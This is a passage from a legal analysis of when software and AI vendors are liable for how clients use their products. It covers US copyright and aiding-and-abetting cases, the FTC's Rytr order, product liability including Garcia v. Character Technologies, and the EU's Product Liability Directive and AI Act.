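Prosecutors failed to convince a jury that Jitesh Thakkar knew what his trading program was for, even though he wrote it for one customer. A vendor with thousands of clients may know only that some of them will misuse its software. American courts have long held that such general knowledge does not make a seller liable for what buyers do. The Supreme Court observed in a 1911 copyright case, quoted in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog, that a liquor seller's "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" of a buyer's unlawful plans is not enough. The defendant, a film company, still lost because it had advertised its film for the use that infringed a novel's copyright.

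Five Supreme Court decisions since 1984 have developed this distinction. *Sony*, *Grokster* and *Cox* are binding only in copyright cases. *Twitter v. Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* apply the general law of aiding and abetting, which is more relevant when plaintiffs accuse a vendor of helping a landlord or employer discriminate.

### The copyright rule: Sony, Grokster and Cox

Universal and Disney sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorder to copy their films and programmes from television. The studios sought nothing from the viewers themselves. A federal appeals court held Sony liable, reasoning that nearly all television is copyrighted and that copying it was the machine's main use. In 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. It held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement (taking part in someone else's infringement) if the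 product is merely "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

The Betamax easily met the test. Most owners used it to record a programme and watch it once at a more convenient time, which the Court found lawful. Sports made up 7.3% of recordings in Sony's survey, and the professional leagues testified that they did not object to the recording. Sony's awareness that some buyers would infringe did not matter, because the test concerns what the product can do.

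Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing software and earned money from advertisements. A statistician hired by the film studios found that nearly 90% of the files available on one of the networks were copyrighted. The companies kept no central index and could not tell who was copying what. The lower courts ruled in their favour because the software also had lawful uses, but in 2005 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling. Under its inducement rule, a company that distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that follows, whatever lawful uses the product has. The plaintiff must prove that purpose through "clear expression or other affirmative steps".

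In MGM v. Grokster, the studios had plenty of evidence that Grokster and StreamCast intended to promote infringement. StreamCast had aimed its software at users of Napster, a file-sharing service that courts were about to shut down, and one proposed advertisement asked, "What will you do to get around it?" Both companies helped users who wrote in with questions about playing copyrighted films. The Court also counted against them that neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files and that their advertising income grew with use, though it said the income alone would not prove intent. It added that ordinary technical support and product updates do not create liability on their own. The Court sent the case back to the lower court and left open how much lawful use is "substantial" when most use is unlawful.

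Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, knew more than Sony had. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the record companies sent it 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The appeals court threw out the award but agreed that Cox was liable for continuing to serve customers it knew were infringing.

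On March 25, 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. Because it limits liability to these two cases, the rule is stricter than *Grokster*, in which the Court had said that *Sony* did not displace other theories of secondary liability.

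Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to that restriction. Her opinion relies on the general law of aiding and abetting, under which she thought the evidence against Cox also fell short. *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), a notice from AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers, says instead that she wanted to keep the older "material contribution" test, which AIPLA had supported. Under that test, a company was liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it.

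### The general rule: Taamneh and Smith & Wesson

In 2017 a gunman acting for the Islamic State (ISIS) killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal statute that makes a person liable for aiding an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies had knowingly let ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms, and that their algorithms had recommended its posts.

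In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court applied a three-part test for aiding and abetting from an older appeals court decision. Someone else must commit a wrongful act that causes injury, the defendant must be generally aware of its role in an unlawful activity, and the defendant must knowingly and substantially assist the wrongful act. The family suing the platforms over an ISIS attack had adequately alleged the first two elements. They failed on the third because they did not connect the platforms to the attack or allege that the companies gave ISIS any special treatment. A plaintiff with weak evidence of knowledge needs stronger evidence of assistance, and vice versa. When the complaint is mainly that the defendant failed to act, both must be strong.

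The recommendation algorithms did not help the family's case, because by the family's own account they matched any content with any user likely to view it. A vendor of screening software such as SafeRent could not easily make the same argument, because SafeRent itself produced the score it sent to landlords, whereas Twitter displayed posts that ISIS had written.

Two years later the Court dismissed Mexico's suit against seven American gun manufacturers. A federal law shields gun makers from most claims over criminal use of their products, so Mexico had to allege that they had aided dealers who sold illegally to drug cartels. Justice Elena Kagan's unanimous opinion, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes at length, accepted that the manufacturers know such sales happen. But an ordinary merchant does not become an accomplice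 by selling goods that it knows some buyers will misuse. To be one, it must "participate in" the crime as something it wishes to bring about, and try to make it succeed.

Kagan contrasted the manufacturers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that the Court had found guilty in 1943 of helping a doctor sell morphine illegally. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Direct Sales sold this one 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. Federal officials had warned the company that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source, yet it gave him special discounts for his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods. By Mexico's own account, the gun manufacturers treated all dealers alike. They also sold through independent distributors, and Mexico had not named any rogue dealer that they knew about.

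*Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* each interpreted a particular federal statute, and the Court decided both on the complaint alone. They matter beyond those statutes because the Court drew its test from the common law. A state court can still read a state ban on aiding discrimination more broadly. Legislatures can also set a lower standard, as Congress did in the Consumer Financial Protection Act, which makes reckless assistance enough for liability.

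### The FTC's theory: supplying the means of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue suppliers without proving that they aided anyone. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and in 1963 a federal appeals court held that those who give others the means to mislead the public "are themselves guilty" of violating it. The Commission calls this supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. The supplier is directly liable, although its liability depends on what someone else may do with the product.

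The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which courts or the Commission have accepted the theory:

- The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- The product or service is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to violate section 5.

"Reason to know" is a much lower standard than the purpose that *Smith & Wesson* requires. A supplier can be liable under it for ignoring obvious signs, even if it would have preferred its customers to be honest. Only the Commission can enforce section 5, so the theory's practical effect depends on how the current commissioners use it.

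### Rytr and the review generator

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that had a feature called "Testimonial & Review". In September 2024, as part of a group of AI enforcement actions called Operation AI Comply, the Federal Trade Commission accused the company of violating section 5 of the FTC Act. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the Commission alleged that the feature produced genuine-sounding reviews from minimal input and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. It concluded that the feature's "likely only use" was to help people post fake reviews.

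The complaint alleged in two counts that Rytr had supplied the means to deceive consumers and that offering the feature was unfair. Under the statute, a practice is unfair only if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Rytr settled, and its order banned it from offering any service dedicated to, or promoted for, generating reviews or testimonials. The Commission approved the order on December 16, 2024, over the dissents of two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak.

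Ferguson argued that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, word processors and billboards. He and Holyoak noted that the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew its customers were using the reviews to deceive anyone. Ferguson warned that punishing a tool's maker because somebody might use the tool for fraud risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle".

By December 2025 Ferguson was chairman, and he and Mark Meador, also a Republican, were the only members of the five-seat commission, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). On December 22 they set the order aside with Rytr's consent. They found that the complaint fitted none of the three situations, because Rytr had not written deceptive marketing material, the feature had honest uses such as drafting a review for a real customer to edit, and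 nobody had alleged that any false review was published. They rejected the unfairness count for lack of evidence of injury. They also relied on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which told the FTC to undo orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". Inside Privacy's *FTC sets aside Rytr final order pursuant to White House AI Action* notes that this was the first time the agency had acted on that instruction.

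The missing evidence of publication is the strongest objection to the 2024 case. An agency that suspects fake reviews can look for them, and a complaint that traced one subscriber's output to a shopping website would have been much harder to dismiss. The comparison with pencils is weaker, because a pencil does not make up the details of a hotel stay for a writer who was never there, and Rytr offered a feature labelled for reviews. The volume of reviews was also a warning sign, since nobody has tens of thousands of purchases to review. Whether that volume gave Rytr "reason to know" of deception is a fair question. In its 2025 order, the agency said only that the complaint had not made the connection.

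No court ruled on the case in either year. The Commission kept the means-and-instrumentalities theory and disputed only its application to Rytr, so a later Commission could bring a similar case with better facts. The current Commission is unlikely to do so. According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, the administration told the FTC to check that investigations begun under President Biden do not advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation.

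### Whether a high standard rewards vendors for not looking

Courts set the standard high mainly to protect lawful customers. If Cox had faced a billion-dollar verdict for each group of subscribers it failed to disconnect, it would have had to disconnect people on suspicion. Its customers include hospitals, military bases and university housing, where one person's illegal download could have left everyone else without a connection. Cox's press release *MAJOR VICTORY* (2026) presented the ruling as a win for Americans who rely on the internet. In *Taamneh* the Court worried that ordinary merchants could become liable for any misuse of their goods, "no matter how attenuated their relationship with the wrongdoer", as quoted in Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*.

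Sotomayor objected in *Cox* that the majority's rule would let a provider sell a connection to every known infringer "without lifting a finger" to prevent infringement. In 1998 Congress had offered internet providers immunity from some copyright claims if they adopted a policy of terminating repeat infringers. Providers have little use for that immunity if they face no liability, and Cox's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the provision would no longer have any effect. Thomas answered that the 1998 law created defences and did not itself make anyone liable.

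Sotomayor would let a court infer intent when a supplier is practically certain that a particular customer will break the law, as when someone hands a gun to a person about to shoot. Cox was not liable under that test because the notices it received identified an internet connection, not the person using it. Another company could get the same protection by not learning more about its customers. Under the majority's test, a vendor can investigate its clients fairly safely because knowledge alone does not make it liable, but it has no legal reason to act on what it finds. A test based on actual knowledge would give it a reason to act, but would also discourage it from investigating.

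Standards that include recklessness or "reason to know" deal better with vendors that avoid learning what their clients do, because deliberate ignorance is no defence. The False Claims Act, under which the makers of medical-record software paid their settlements, works this way. The intent standard also protects ignorance less than it may seem to. StreamCast turned down an offer of help to monitor infringement and blocked the internet addresses of people it believed were monitoring its network, and the Court included both acts in its account of the company's unlawful purpose. Cox's warnings and suspensions, by contrast, helped to show that it had not encouraged infringement. But conduct like StreamCast's only supports other evidence of purpose, and a vendor that quietly keeps no records leaves much less evidence.

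### A product sold once and a service that continues

In *Sony* the Court stressed that the company's only contact with Betamax users came at the moment of sale. It distinguished Sony's case from those in which the defendant could control how others used copyrighted works. Most software vendors today, by contrast, run the product on their own servers, update it, keep logs and can cut off a client's access. Developers of foundation models threaten to do so in their published usage policies.

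That continuing contact has not been enough by itself to make a supplier liable. Twitter and Cox could both have withdrawn their services, and both won. In *Taamneh*, the Court found no general duty to cut off customers who use a communications service for illicit ends, and added that even if one existed, breaching it would not have turned the platforms' distant inaction into substantial assistance. But Cox could not see what its subscribers did online, and the companies in *Taamneh* had billions of users. A vendor of business software may have a few hundred clients, each with a signed contract, a named account manager and settings that the vendor's staff can read.

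Suppose a Massachusetts landlord sets its screening software to reject every applicant with a housing voucher, which state law forbids, and the vendor's support staff notice. If the vendor does nothing, it can argue under *Smith & Wesson* that it merely failed to stop a customer. But it knows which client is breaking the law and how, and its servers carry out each rejection. Mexico could not show that the gun makers had such knowledge. Sotomayor's reasoning would support finding intent here. The majority's test in *Cox* would protect the vendor because the software has lawful uses, but that test applies to copyright, not housing. The Supreme Court has not decided a case like this. If an account manager helps the landlord write the rule, the case for liability is much stronger, because the vendor has given that client particular help, as Direct Sales did with its discounts and Practice Fusion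 did when it built alerts for a drug company.

One copyright doctrine, vicarious liability, does depend on the power to stop misuse. It applies when a company profits directly from an infringement and declines to exercise a right to stop or limit it. The record companies also won on this ground at trial, but the appeals court reversed because Cox earned the same fees whether or not its subscribers infringed. The Supreme Court did not review that ruling. A service that charges by use is more exposed, since each infringing use may bring in money. Discrimination and consumer law have no direct equivalent, so a plaintiff there has to prove agency or assistance, or find a statute that requires the vendor to act.

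## Product liability and the maker of a component

A plaintiff who accuses a vendor of assisting a client usually has to prove what the vendor knew or intended. A product liability claim can succeed without that proof. Under strict liability, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes, even if it took care and never knew who would use the product. The law applies mainly to bodily injury and property damage, so it offers little to an applicant whom SafeRent's score kept out of an apartment. It may help a patient injured because medical-record software failed to show a drug interaction.

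### Bad designs and missing warnings

American product liability is mostly state law. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Courts in Florida and some other states ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Plaintiffs can usually name an alternative design for an app, such as an age check or a confirmation screen. Naming one for a large language model is harder, because training a model to stop giving one kind of bad answer may make other answers worse.

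A well-designed product can still be defective if the seller failed to warn of a foreseeable risk. The plaintiff then has to show that a warning would have prevented the injury, and the claim usually fails if the injured person already knew of the danger or never read the warnings supplied. A software vendor's warnings normally go to the client, so a patient or tenant may never see them.

### Whether software counts as a product

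Courts developed strict liability for physical goods. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which Florida follows, lists a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products. The *Restatement (Third)* defines a product as tangible property but also includes other things, such as electricity, that people distribute and use in a similar way. Neither settles whether software is a product.

Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida reviewed the cases on whether software is a product in her 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, including the contents of video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* books that plaintiffs blamed for violence. Software is more likely to count as a product when the complaint concerns how it works. In 2022 a Florida trial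 court held that Lyft's app was a product because the plaintiff blamed it for distracting the Lyft driver who had hit them. In California in 2023, a state judge thought Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge let claims about particular features of several social media platforms proceed.

Henson writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, a 2026 law review article, that courts used to dismiss most claims about harmful algorithms early, but that more of these claims now survive a motion to dismiss. Courts dismissed them either because they did not regard algorithms as products or because free-speech law or Section 230, a statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post, barred the claim.

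Most of these cases concern apps that anyone can download. Business software is often harder to classify, because the vendor may install it, adapt it to the client and keep running it, which looks like a service. Plaintiffs can still sue a service provider for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. According to IAPP, a federal judge held that Accenture, which ran information technology for the hotel company Marriott, owed Marriott's guests a duty to protect their data. The judge gave heavy weight to Accenture's close involvement in maintaining the security systems.

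### When the maker of a part is liable

A foundation model inside another company's app resembles a part inside a machine. Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third)* makes the supplier of a part liable for harm done by the finished product in two situations:

- The part itself is defective, and the defect causes the harm.
- The supplier substantially participates in integrating the part into the design of the product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

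Suppose a company sells standard electric motors, and a customer builds one into a meat slicer without a blade guard. The motor works as it should, so its maker is not liable. If the motor company's engineers helped design the slicer and left off the guard, the company may be liable. The rule spares suppliers from checking every customer's design, which they may not be competent to do.

Ordinary cooperation with the manufacturer of the finished product does not count as substantial participation in integrating a component into it. In 2006 a federal court in Florida held that designing seats for Saturn cars together with the carmaker did not by itself mean that a company had substantially participated in integrating them. Giving technical advice about the part is not normally enough either.

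The substantial modification defence protects manufacturers of both components and finished products from liability if someone changed the product after sale and the change caused the injury. Many states do not accept this defence if the manufacturer should have foreseen the change. This limit matters for foundation models because developers sell them for others to adapt, and many provide tools for doing so.

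Under the client specification defence, which IAPP calls the contract specification defence, a company that builds to a client's design is not liable for a defect in that design unless the danger was so obvious that a competent builder would have refused the work. IAPP advises AI vendors to document exactly what the client asked for. A vendor that wrote screening rules to a landlord's specifications could use such a record in its defence, but the record would also prove that the vendor knew the rules.

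The sophisticated buyer defence mainly applies to claims of failure to warn. A chemical supplier need not warn a chemical company about dangers that any chemist knows, and it can often rely on that company to warn its own workers and customers. A model developer can similarly argue that every software company knows language models make things up. The argument is weaker for a flaw that only the developer could have found, such as one that appeared in its unpublished tests.

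### Google's part in Character.AI

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of heavy use of Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters and celebrities. She sued Character Technologies, which made the app, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. She also sued Google, which had not released the app, so her case against it depended on its earlier, indirect role.

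She alleged that Shazeer and De Freitas developed LaMDA, a conversational language model, while working at Google. In 2021 they asked to release it to the public, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a machine's words. The two men left that November to found Character Technologies. In May 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud services, including the specialised chips that ran its model, in return for a note convertible into shares. In August 2024, after Sewell's death, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal that gave it a licence to the company's model and brought the founders back as employees.

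Google replied that it was only an investor and a service provider. A spokesperson denied that the company had made or run any part of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

On May 21, 2025, Conway refused to dismiss the claims against Google. She treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the chatbots' imitation of human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

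Conway held that Google could be liable as the maker of a component. Character Technologies' use of technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public would not have been enough, so a company does not become a component maker by publishing its research. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design. Conway relied on the second part of the component rule and found substantial participation mainly in Google's cloud services, without which, according to the complaint, Character.AI "wouldn't be a product". The alleged defect was the model's human-like manner, which carried over into the app.

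The reasoning on participation is weak. Every company that runs a large language model needs many chips, and renting them out does not amount to helping decide how a chatbot talks to children. If supplying computing power were enough, the large cloud companies would be component makers for much of the AI industry. Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, welcomed the ruling in roughly those terms, telling Law360 it was historic that Google could be liable for supplying the app's digital infrastructure. Garcia's stronger argument was that the same engineers had allegedly first built the model at Google. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog describes Character.AI as developed inside Google, spun out and then brought partly back. A developer that sells access to its model on standard terms has no comparable history with its customers.

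Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Florida law requires actual knowledge of the wrong for such a claim, and she inferred it from Google's internal research on LaMDA's dangers. She distinguished *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court case about ISIS's use of social media, because Twitter had offered its service to everyone while Google had tailored its services to one company. Knowing that LaMDA had dangers is not the same as knowing that a different company's finished app was defective. The Supreme Court decided *Smith & Wesson* two weeks after her ruling, and Google could have argued that Garcia's allegations fell short of the intent that decision requires, although it concerned a federal statute.

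The parties agreed to settle on January 7, 2026. CNN reporter Duffy wrote that the settlement included Google and both founders, and that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Duffy could not immediately obtain the terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. Conway had ruled only on the complaint, so the court never weighed evidence about Google's contribution to the model or the chatbots' effect on Sewell.

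### Europe's answer: software is a product

American courts are divided over whether software is a product, but the European Union has settled the question by legislation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law of 1985 and defines "product" to include software. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, which left products launched on that day covered by neither law, but a correction in May 2026 fixed the date.

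In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council say that it makes no difference whether software runs on a device or in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system is a manufacturer. Information is not a product, however, and neither is source code alone. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a health column telling readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's maker could argue that a wrong answer is also just information. The injured user would reply that the program produced the answer, and that a program designed to respond to one person's symptoms is unlike a printed column.

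Software is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including foreseeable misuse, and any ability to learn after release. A manufacturer cannot make a dangerous product safe by listing its possible side effects. It also cannot escape liability by blaming a later update, or the lack of a safety update, if that was within its control. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, and a developer running a model on its own servers can always do so.

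### Component makers and people who modify products

If a defective component makes a product defective, the Directive lets the injured person claim the full loss from the maker of either. No contract can limit that right, although the two companies may argue afterwards about who should bear the cost. The plaintiff need not show that the component maker took part in designing the finished product, but the component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the product's design or from instructions the product's maker gave it. The American and European rules therefore address much the same question, but in Europe the component maker has the burden of proof.

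A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then markets it, becomes its manufacturer. Product safety rules define which modifications are substantial. Where they set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, and creates or increases a hazard. The company can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part it did not modify. The EU AI Act has a separate rule on who takes on a developer's duties by modifying a model.

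Applying this to fine-tuning is difficult because "control" includes modifications that the manufacturer authorises or consents to. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service on its own servers seems to authorise it. The modified model would then remain within the developer's control, and the developer would remain liable. The preamble supports the opposite conclusion for integration, since merely making it technically possible to connect two products is not consent. A developer would argue that it consents to customisation in general but not to a particular dangerous result. The text does not resolve this, and national courts will need to ask the Court of Justice.

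Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects instead of the maker. The exemption may not cover a company that gives away a model to attract paying customers for its other services. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian blog post on the new rules, Januschewsky (2026) doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify. The exemption also does not apply if users provide personal data in exchange for the software, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

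### Proving a defect in a system nobody outside can inspect

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Under the Directive, once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in a form people can understand. The order must be proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets. This is a larger change in Europe than it would be in the United States, which already has discovery.

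The Directive also requires courts to presume a defect or causation in some cases, unless the defendant disproves it. They must presume a defect if the defendant withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, they must presume causation. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example and says that a claimant need not explain how the AI system works.

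The manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Countries may keep existing rules that deny this defence, and Finland plans to do so, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, a tracker by Covington lawyers Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025, updated August 2026). The defence could matter a great deal to developers of language models, who often learn of a failure only after users have found it. However, the standard is the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, so a developer cannot use the defence just because it failed to look for the defect.

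### Losses the Directive leaves out

Only individuals can recover compensation under the Directive. It covers death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the person did not use professionally. It does not cover property used only for work. Discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves give rise to a claim, so Louis's lost apartment and Mobley's rejected job applications would fall outside it. Other national and EU laws may still help people with such losses, but the Directive's presumptions would not apply.

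The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims, including some discrimination claims, easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament are now split over whether to bring such rules back. One Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

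### Which countries have enacted it

Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Freeman and colleagues listed Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted laws by mid-August. Januschewsky reports that Germany passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, while Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill in November that would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Slovakia had published bills by August. In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no meaningful public progress in France, Spain, Poland and several smaller countries.

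The delay matters because an individual generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until the country has enacted it. Until then, a person injured in a country that is late has to rely on the older national law, which judges must read in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows. Finland's and Sweden's drafts also drop the word "excessive" from the test for difficulties of proof, according to Faegre Drinker, which would make the presumptions easier to use. The Directive forbids countries to be more generous to claimants than its text unless it says otherwise, so manufacturers may challenge that change.

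### A medical-advice app on a licensed model

Suppose a start-up licenses a language model, writes instructions for it, connects it to a database of medicines and sells the result as a health app. A woman who takes a blood thinner asks the app whether she can use ibuprofen for a sore knee. The app tells her it is safe, and she has a serious stomach bleed, a known risk of taking the two drugs together.

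In the United States she would first sue the start-up, which would say that a wrong answer is information and not a defective product. Following Conway's distinction, she would argue instead that the app was badly designed because it did not ask about her other medicines or check them against the database. She could also sue the model's developer, arguing that the model itself was defective. That claim would be hard to win, because a general-purpose model that sometimes makes medical mistakes, and comes with warnings about them, may still be reasonably safe for most of its uses. Otherwise she would need to show that the developer substantially participated in integrating the model into the app. Providing ordinary access to the model over the internet should not be enough, despite *Garcia*, but her case would be much stronger if the developer's engineers had fine-tuned the model on medical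 questions for the start-up and helped test the app.

In an EU country that has enacted the Directive, she could sue both companies for her whole loss, including medical costs and lost earnings. She would ask the court to order disclosure of the app's instructions, logs and test results. If the app broke a mandatory medical device rule meant to prevent such injuries, the court would presume that it was defective. To hold the developer liable, she would still have to show that the model was a defective component, though the same presumptions would help her.

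The developer's liability would then depend on what caused the wrong answer. If the start-up had instructed the model to keep its answers short and never suggest seeing a doctor, the developer could blame the app's design. An outdated database would also be the start-up's responsibility. But if the unmodified model gave the same dangerous answer, the developer could not blame the app so easily. It might cite a licence term forbidding medical use to argue that the use was not foreseeable, but that argument would fail if the developer had advertised the model to health companies. If a volunteer group had released the model free of charge, outside any business, only the start-up would be liable.

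## Laws that divide duties between developers and deployers

In the medical-app example, the patient and the two companies would learn who was responsible only after the injury, and probably only by going to court. The European Union's AI Act and a Colorado law instead assign duties to the developer in advance. Neither gives an injured person a new claim for compensation. Some U.S. senators want to create claims against developers, while other senators and the White House want to limit such claims.

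### How a client becomes the provider under the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system, or commissions one, and sells or uses it under its own name. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Providers of these systems must manage the risks, document the system, make human oversight possible and check compliance before release. Deployers have lighter duties, mainly to follow the instructions, supervise the system and monitor its performance. The list does not mention tenant screening or rent-setting, though a score like SafeRent's, which relied heavily on debts and credit history, might count as a credit assessment.

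A client can take over the provider's duties without meaning to. Under Article 25, reproduced with the 2026 amendments in the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens to a deployer, distributor or other third party that does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
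- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

If an employer subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot and instructs it to rank CVs, it has given the system a high-risk purpose. The employer therefore becomes the provider, even though it has trained nothing and written no code. It must show that the system is accurate and well documented, which it probably can't do without help from the chatbot's maker.

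Under Article 25, the original maker stops being the provider of that system but must still help the new provider. It must hand over adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing, a list added by the 2026 amendments. The maker does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service may be enough, and an employer that ignores it has all the provider's duties and no right to assistance.

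A vendor that builds a CV-ranking product on a licensed model is the provider from the start, and a different paragraph of the Act covers its supplier. The vendor and supplier must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give so that the vendor can comply fully. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how the developer of a model that anyone can download would sign an agreement with each company that builds on it. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues more broadly that real supply chains are often much more complex and changeable than the roles the Act defines.

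### What the developer of a general-purpose model must disclose

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply regardless of what customers use the models for. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model to keep documentation for companies that plan to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their own duties. An annex lists the minimum contents, such as the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, the size of the inputs it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. The developer must also have a copyright policy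 and publish a summary of its training content. If the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", the developer must assess and reduce that risk. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk need not prepare the documentation.

The annex does not require tests of how the model treats different groups of people in a particular job. A hiring-software vendor would learn what kind of data the model was trained on, but not necessarily whether it ranks older applicants lower. The vendor would have to test for that itself or obtain the results under the written agreement. The documentation goes to the companies that build on the model, and a rejected applicant has no right to see it.

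### When modifying a model makes the modifier its provider

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The Act has no separate category for fine-tuners, so the European Commission had to decide when one becomes the provider of a new model. Its 2025 guidelines base this on the amount of computation. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute, and even then its duties cover only the modification.

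An annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) gives two methods of estimating compute, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture. For a typical language model, a common architecture-based estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed in training.

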